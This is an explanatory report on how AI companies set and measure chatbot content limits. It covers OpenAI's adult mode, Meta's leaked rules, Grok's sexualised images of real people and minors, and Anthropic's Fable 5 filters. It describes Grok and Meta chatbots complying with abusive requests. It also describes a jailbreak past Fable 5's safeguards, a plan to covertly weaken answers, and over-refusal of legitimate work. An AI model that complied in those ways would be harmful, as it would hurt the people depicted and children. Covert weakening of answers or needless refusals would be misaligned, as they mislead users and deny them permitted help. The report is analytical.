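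After a backlash against OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults, Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He added that minors needed significant protection and that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). The investor Mark Cuban doubted that parents and schools would trust these protections and warned that the plan could "backfire. Hard" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

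Cuban's worry depends on how well OpenAI can tell adults from minors. An age check can err in two ways, much as refusals can. Suppose that 100,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are under 18, and that its age check catches 95% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Then 5,000 minors get the adult settings and 45,000 adults get the teenage ones. A stricter check that caught 99% of minors might misjudge 15% of adults, which would leave 1,000 minors with the adult settings but restrict 135,000 adults.

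OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that some adults objected when it classed them as teenagers. Minors classed as adults probably won't complain, so a company that relies on complaints will hear mostly about misclassified adults. Asking those adults for proof of age would fix most of their misclassifications, but they would have to give up some privacy.

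OpenAI missed the December date for adult mode and then a new target of early 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the company was postponing the feature to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as the model's intelligence and personality, but that it still believed in treating adults like adults. OpenAI then put adult mode on indefinite hold. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes this as part of a shift towards business products, which also led OpenAI to close its video app, Sora. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotica remained.

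The plan also had opponents inside the company. Thubron reports that Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against it. OpenAI later fired her. The company says it did so because of an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Investors, who had by then seen the scandal over Grok's images, were also worried.

Commercial considerations therefore seem to have counted both for and against adult mode. Altman wanted to please users who found ChatGPT too restrictive, but investors feared the consequences and OpenAI decided that other products mattered more. Since adult mode never launched, it can't explain GPT-5.3 Instant's lower score for sexual content, and nobody could test whether it would have exposed more minors to erotica.

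### Meta's rules for chatbots

OpenAI announced its plan publicly, but Meta's rules became known only because Reuters obtained an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and reported on it in August 2025. The document covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Global News, which carried the report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

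The document was about 200 pages long and included a section on users who describe themselves as children. It allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages allowing flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

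Meta's written policy itself failed to protect minors. Under these rules, a chatbot that flirted with a child would not have added to Meta's count of harmful compliance, and one that declined would have been over-refusing. Outsiders can object to a bad policy only if they can read it, and they could read this one only because it was leaked.

The document set a minimum standard. eWeek notes that the outputs the document classed as acceptable were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so Meta may not have wanted its chatbots to behave this way. But if the rules don't penalise a reply, even a tiny weight on user approval in training will push the model towards giving that reply to users who like it. Meta has trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, though there is no evidence here that it used them to train romantic role-play.

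The standards are strong evidence of what Meta allowed, but they reveal little about its reasons. US Senator Edward Markey, who has urged Meta to bar minors from its chatbots, notes in a letter that the company called the passage on children an error. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approval of several departments, although reviewers may not have read every example in a 200-page document.

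*Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* connects the rules with Meta's push into AI companions and with Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about a "loneliness epidemic". A company that hopes to sell companionship has a reason to allow romance, but this commercial motive is inferred from Meta's strategy. The rules were also permissive about false medical information and racist arguments, where Meta's gain is less obvious. That could mean Meta was reluctant to have its chatbots refuse requests in general, or that it drafted the rules carelessly. Messages between the people who approved the rules would be much better evidence of the motive.

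Adults can also be vulnerable, and an age check does not screen them out. On the same day, Reuters reported that a retired man had died in an accident after one of Meta's chatbots, playing a flirtatious woman, convinced him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York.

### What xAI wanted from Grok

xAI treated permissiveness as a selling point from the start. The company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

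*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of what happened inside xAI. It draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he pressed staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to it. Within weeks xAI released Ani, a sexualised companion character.

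xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By that summer, two people said, the company had dropped this rule for some of the work and staff were training Grok on explicit conversations.

Two former employees later told The Information that adult content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to Engadget's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*. The evidence behind that figure and the *Post*'s reporting varies in quality.

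| Evidence | Grade | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions telling companion characters to keep users chatting | Internal document | xAI designed its companions to hold people's attention |
| Waiver asking staff to accept work with sexual material | Internal document | xAI deliberately prepared to handle this content |
| The writer Ashley St. Clair says Musk messaged engineers to make Grok more "based" | Named testimony | Musk influenced Grok's behaviour directly |
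| Musk promoted "user active seconds" | Unnamed sources | Time spent was a goal for Grok as a whole |
| Adult content was most of Grok's traffic | Unnamed sources | Stricter refusals could have cost xAI a lot of usage |
| Daily downloads rose 72% in early January 2026 | Inference from timing | The scandal may have attracted users |

xAI's instructions for its companion characters are the best evidence of a commercial motive at any of the three companies. In one, xAI told a character to create a connection that left users "wanting more right now". In another, it suggested that the character ask a fun question or tell a story whenever the conversation stalled. The instructions show what xAI wanted from its companions, but not why it failed to stop people from digitally undressing strangers in photographs.

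The other evidence has weaknesses too. St. Clair is in a custody dispute with Musk, and her account is more about his influence than his reasons. The rise in downloads is from the first 19 days of December to the same days in January, and Musk was promoting a new model at the time. Some people may also have downloaded the app out of curiosity because it was in the news.

### Images of real people

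In December 2025 xAI added Grok's image-editing tools to X, where anyone with an account could use them on other people's photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

Millions of failures can be such a small share of total output that the failure rate sounds reassuring to anyone who doesn't know what the failures were. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated in its filings for a stock market listing that Grok generated 10 billion images a month in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*. At that rate, Grok would have made about 3.7 billion images in 11 days, and the 3 million counted by the nonprofit are less than 0.1% of those. The comparison is inexact because the nonprofit counted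 only images on X.

Musk said publicly that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States. That is a deliberate policy for adults and involves no real people. The companies had also promised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). By that standard, undressing a real person in images was harmful compliance. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users had often asked for this since the spring of 2025, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. No comparable figure exists from before xAI loosened its rules, so it is unknown how much, if at all, Grok's refusals weakened.

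The permissive policy for adults probably made the failures more likely. An image generator that was never trained to depict nudity is bad at undressing anyone, but when one can depict it, the only protection left is its ability to recognise real people and children and refuse. Engadget, summarising a report by The Information, says that xAI's engineers struggled to allow sexual chat while blocking anything involving children, and found no "quick fixes".

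Grok's instructions made that distinction harder. The lawsuit Rankin describes, filed by Virginia in November 2026, quotes published system prompts that instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. OpenAI also tells its models to assume good intentions, but its example is the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting. A model that wrongly trusts that request gives a thief fairly ordinary tips, while one that misjudges the age of someone in a sexual image can create child abuse material.

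xAI had few other safeguards to catch these mistakes. Its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens, and staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. X's filters mostly looked for child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which a newly generated image wouldn't match. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* also found that Grok was poor at identifying teenage users.

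Virginia alleges that all this was a business strategy. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes the state's claim that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Fox 5 DC also reports the allegation that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen restrictions on the image generator while xAI trailed its rivals. Oregon filed a similar suit on the same day. Rankin notes that both suits draw heavily on news investigations, so they don't fully corroborate the *Post*'s account. For instance, the claim about the tiny safety team appears in both the *Post* article and Virginia's complaint.

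### xAI's restrictions and the regulators

In January 2026 X limited image editing to paying subscribers. According to Virginia's complaint, X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose 18% in a single day, while the separate Grok app and website remained free. The state argues that X had merely made the abuse profitable. A paywall makes users easier to identify but doesn't improve the model's decisions about what to refuse.

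Later that month X announced that it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever doing so was illegal, and that the Grok app would do the same. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app. Reuters found that Grok continued to sexualise pictures of people even when told that the people pictured had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). State investigators reported similar results shortly before Virginia sued in November. When Grok blocked one of their requests, its reply identified the words that had triggered the filter.

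The company blames the people who misuse its tools. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixes the fault when someone tricks it. In response to the November lawsuits, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" got around them. X's safety account added that those users had "deliberately" broken the terms of service, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Some users did trade tricks for evading the filters, but most would not have needed them if Grok really complied with 90% of ordinary requests to undress someone.

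Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI let X's users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images* from the DC Attorney General's office. Stempel (2026) reports that Baltimore sued in March. SpaceX told potential investors that Grok's more "irreverent" features were a risk, and set aside $530 million for possible legal costs.

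In early December the European Union banned AI tools that undress people without their consent. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* traces the ban to the Grok scandal. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule or just better enforcement of its existing ones. The European Commission has been investigating X under the existing rules since January.

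The British regulator, Ofcom, reported in October that it had finished gathering evidence on X and would decide whether the company had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. The company nevertheless agreed to stop people in Britain from using the app to make or view pornographic images, and from having sexually explicit conversations with companions such as Ani. It could presumably apply the same limits in other countries, so it is choosing to allow this content for adults where it still does. Protecting people in photographs is harder because Grok has to recognise that they are real, and the tests by Reuters and Virginia suggest that it still often fails to do so.

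## Claude Fable 5: strict filters and the customers who objected

xAI started with weak safeguards and tightened them after regulators intervened. Anthropic started from the other end with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would catch many harmless requests. Customers objected, and within three months Anthropic had relaxed several of the filters. In between, it tightened one of them to settle a dispute with the US government that had taken the model offline for nearly three weeks.

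### What the filters catch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5's extra classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and the development of frontier AI models.

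When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Through the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to the same fallback. A count of refusals would therefore include the API blocks but not the fallbacks in the apps.

Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. That is surely right for someone who wants a lab result explained, but less convincing for a specialist who pays for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 can't do the job.

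The biology filter was the broadest. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity filter was more selective, with four categories that Anthropic published in July.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
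| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

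Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it still blocks the "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifier misses and makes jailbreaks less effective. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for suspected harm, requests become dangerous at 70, and the classifier blocks anything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points would get a harmless request with a true score of 55 past the filter. A dangerous request with a true score of 75 would now score 55, and the classifier would still block it. If the cutoff were 60, the same jailbreak would get the dangerous request through.

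### How often the filters fired

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to legitimate users, not a false-positive rate. Anthropic does not seem to have published a false-positive rate for Fable 5's ordinary traffic.

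A session can also contain many requests, so a small chance of triggering a filter on each one adds up, as the chance of error did in ChatGPT's long conversations. If triggers are independent and occur in 5% of 20-request sessions, the rate is only about 0.26% per request. Real triggers are probably concentrated among people who work in the restricted subjects, so a few users would see them very often and most would see none.

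In its research papers on constitutional classifiers, which learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, Anthropic had used extra refusals to test whether a filter was practical to deploy. The 2025 paper reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of production traffic, and the 2026 follow-up reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. A developer can set a limit on such a figure by choosing the cutoff that stops as many harmful requests as possible while adding no more than, say, half a percentage point to refusals. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead prioritised the safety targets of robustness and coverage, and left precision for later so that it could launch sooner.

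A limit on the average refusal rate would not have protected every customer. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, a filter could block a quarter of it and raise the overall refusal rate by only half a percentage point.

The filters affected some benchmarks more than others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the test marked blocked questions as wrong, and Fable 5 would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions. On a second test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the filters diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. These rates imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

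Any such measurement can go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unreviewed test using MMLU questions, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change even when the model does not.

### The intervention that users could not see

Anthropic originally handled requests about frontier model development differently from the other three subjects. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Its methods could include altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

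Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected. The true share is probably lower, since companies that build AI models are presumably heavy users. None of these interventions would show up in a refusal rate, because the model does not decline the requests.

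Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. The company's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, so the restriction also protected its business.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Secrecy made this worse, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it.

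Others objected to the restriction itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5's filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently, according to Futurism. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, wrote that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026).

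Anthropic conceded to the objections on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for the other subjects, and return a reason through the API. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

The reversal changed what happens after a request triggers the filter, but there is no sign that Anthropic narrowed the range of requests that trigger it. The threshold may even have become stricter, since the spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly so that it could target requests more narrowly. A visible filter probably has to catch a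 wider range of requests because users who can see when it flags them can reword their requests until it stops. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Why Anthropic suspended the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

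The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic played down the danger. It found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, because most of the models Anthropic named were commercially available.

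Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

The settlement led to more refusals, although the suspension was not a refusal decision. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon technique exposed nothing dangerous, its customers got more false alarms with little gain in safety. The classifier may still have been worth having, since a similar technique could have exposed something dangerous.

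### Complaints in July

Some users felt that Claude had become more reluctant to help in general. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a technology writer described asking for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused, even after he explained that it was fiction. When he repeated the prompts in a new conversation, the same model wrote the scenario without objection.

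He suspected that Anthropic had turned up its safeguards across all its models to satisfy the government, but his experience can't establish that. Fable 5's classifiers do not cover religion, and the refusal came from a different model. Language models also give varying replies to identical prompts, as they did in Kireyev's logs of the *Encanto* request, so one refusal followed by one answer is weak evidence of any change. When the writer deliberately tested Claude again, he met real resistance in only one of about six chats.

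One of his examples does involve the filters. He asked Fable 5 about the biology of an imaginary alien species, and the system immediately switched him to Opus 4.8, which answered a narrower version of the request. Anthropic had said this would happen to most biology questions.

### Fewer interventions in August and September

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

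If the new classifier still catches every harmful and dual-use request that the old one caught, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the old fallbacks were harmless requests.

Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones, which resembles the move from System A to System C, and to a smaller safety margin, which resembles the move from A to B. The company says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. People outside the company therefore cannot rule out an increase in missed requests, and even a small one could matter a great deal in this subject.

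Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The biology figure probably restates the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

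The cybersecurity figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives, while Axios refers to 60% fewer interventions, which would include justified ones. Suppose the old filter blocked 100 requests, 80 of them by mistake. Removing 60% of the mistakes would leave 52 blocks. Removing 60% of all blocks would leave 40, and some of the 60 removed blocks might have stopped an attack.

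Anthropic also acknowledges that part of the fall came from a change in the rules. In July it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding complex vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, although it still blocks requests to write exploits for them. So some answers that the July policy would have counted as harmful compliance are acceptable under the September one. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 over a technique for getting it to find vulnerabilities.

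There is a reasonable case for the new rule, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But it is a policy change, and counting it as a reduction in false positives may overstate the filter's accuracy.

Even after these changes, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable trigger rate for Opus 5.5, which it released later that month.

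According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app made such responses less common. The pattern resembles GPT-5.3 Instant's, but these tests covered Anthropic's general usage rules and ran on the model with more permissive safeguards, so they can't show whether narrowing the biology and cybersecurity filters let more harm through.

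Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His is testimony from a named source that strict filters can lose a developer business, though his company benefits when customers spread their work across several models. Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives on the day it launched Fable 5, before most customers had tried it, so the complaints may have affected how quickly it loosened the filters more than whether it did.

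### Different filters for different customers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same trained weights but differ in who can use them and what their safeguards block. Vetted life scientists can get Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned to offer looser cybersecurity filters through its Cyber Verification Program. Organisations accepted into the cyber programme already had reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic later extended the offer to newer models, including Opus 5.5, in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

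OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and introduce less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

The best argument for these tiers is that they help with dual-use requests, where a security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. In Anthropic's account, what separates them is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Let *p* be the chance that the person making a given request is malicious, *H* the harm from helping a malicious user and *B* the benefit of helping a legitimate one. A developer that weighs the two should refuse when

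*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose *H* is 1,000 times *B*, so the developer should refuse whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. If 1% of the members of the public who ask for a certain exploit are malicious, it should refuse them all. If vetting cuts that share to 0.01%, it should answer the vetted users. The developer applies the same rule to both groups and can help more legitimate users without helping more attackers, which it could not do by adjusting a threshold for the general public.

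This depends on the vetting, which in the example has to keep the malicious share below about one in 1,000. Someone using a stolen account, or a dishonest employee, would get help that the public version refuses. Vetting also favours people backed by an institution. An independent researcher or a student may be just as trustworthy as a company's security team but find it harder to prove.

In June, Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers qualified for looser filters through vetting rather than by paying more, so the evidence from that month doesn't support calling the tiers a sale of exemptions. Two later decisions come closer. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, though only to scan code and suggest patches for people to review. In June, Anthropic also required 30 days of data retention for all traffic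 on these models, which it said would help it detect complex attacks, but in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until a replacement system was ready. That exemption removes a check on what the classifiers miss, though it doesn't change what the model refuses.

Tiers also give a developer's most valuable customers looser filters, so it loses less money by leaving mistaken refusals in place for everyone else. Anthropic has not behaved that way so far, since the August update mostly helped ordinary users with health and school questions, while professional biologists still had to apply for access.

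## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing across Anthropic's products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, so if nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but these figures only count blocks. Outsiders can check such a claim only against what developers publish or what a regulator or court makes them hand over.

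### Five companies' system cards

Most major models now come with a system card, but some have launched without one. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, and Nolan (2025) reported that xAI did the same with Grok 4 that July. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August.

The table below compares OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). All five companies have since released newer models.

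| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Prompts | Uncertainty | Earlier model | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Rate of safe replies, by category | Shown on a chart | Hard cases from real use | 95% intervals on some jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Error rates don't represent it |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Rate of harmless replies | Described as rare | Anthropic's own tests | Margin of error noted for some tests | Opus 5 | Blocks reported for Fable models only |
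| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in score | Described as low | Google's own automated tests | Unclear | Gemini 3.0 Pro | No, development tests |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Content-safety results | Refusal rates in cyber tests | Unclear | Confidence intervals | Unclear | No, pre-release tests |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Rate of answers to harmful queries | Unclear | xAI's own dataset, plus outside testers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

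Anthropic's older cards contain the most useful figures because they give rates for both harmful answers and mistaken refusals. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives 99.78% for Opus 4.5. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.23% on benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. If the tests were alike, harmful answers fell from 1.24% to 0.22% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while mistaken refusals nearly doubled. Opus 4.5 seems to have been more cautious, though it may also have been better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

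Anthropic has described similar trade-offs in words. In its tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but refused malicious requests least often. The tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, which may catch some of the malicious requests that a model doesn't refuse.

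OpenAI plots Astra's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and claims a Pareto improvement over its predecessors, meaning that Astra did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A move from System A to System C would look like this. GPT-5.3 Instant's card lacks this comparison. OpenAI could presumably have published both scores for that model, because it had already defined the measures. Its *Evaluations hub* lists one score for avoiding unsafe output and another for complying with benign requests.

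The other three companies disclose less detail. Google reports each score's change in percentage points since the previous model, so a rise in failures from 1% to 2% would look the same as a rise from 20% to 21%. Meta judges in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards and was at "moderate or lower" risk after them, but readers cannot convert those levels into an error rate.

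xAI states that Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. The result doesn't measure over-refusal, and it doesn't cover the image editing that caused the scandal on X. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has separate sections on refusals about child safety, weapons and self-harm, which at least makes it harder for a good average to hide a bad category.

These scores can't be used to rank the companies. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.22% of Anthropic's rule-breaking requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies in 23.5% of one set of conversations about gore. But OpenAI used deliberately hard conversations and tested the model without ChatGPT's filters. The companies also forbid different things. xAI allows sexual chat with adults that OpenAI doesn't, so the same reply could count as a violation at OpenAI and a success at xAI. Testing every model on the same prompts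 would remove the difference in difficulty, but the companies would still disagree about which replies are violations.

### One model with two sets of scores

Even two cards from the same company can report different scores for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, includes new scores for GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Test of GPT-5.3 Instant | Score in March | Score in August |
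|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 0.981 | 0.943 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.926 | 0.901 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.921 | 0.934 |
| Graphic violence (gore) | 0.781 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content | 0.866 | 0.888 |
| Self-harm | 0.895 | 0.846 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.911 | 0.816 |

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it retests the latest version of each older model. It found that some supposed hate violations were permitted translation requests, which may explain the perfect score in August. The 99% that OpenAI reported for newer models in October would be an improvement of 8 points over the March score in the last row, or 17 points over the August score in that row. Neither comparison is reliable unless OpenAI ran the October test in the same way as the earlier one.

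Scores within one card are a better guide, since OpenAI at least reports them as a single comparison. The August scores show that GPT-5.5 Instant handled gore much worse than GPT-5.3, which GPT-5.5 Instant's own card had left unclear. Unsafe replies involving gore rose from 18.8% to 39.6%, then fell to 20.3% after an update in May. For sexual content, they rose from 11.2% to 16.4%, then fell to 1.1%. OpenAI was evidently able to reverse both increases quickly, although the card doesn't establish whether the May update also increased mistaken refusals.

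GPT-5.6 Sol then reversed some of the earlier improvement. Compared with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content and from 3.3% to 9.9% in long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the self-harm increase is statistically significant, but says it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on live users. It had said the same about GPT-5.3 Instant in March, when it promised to investigate why its live tests and benchmarks disagreed. In August it repeated the promise almost word for word, without reporting what the first investigation had found.

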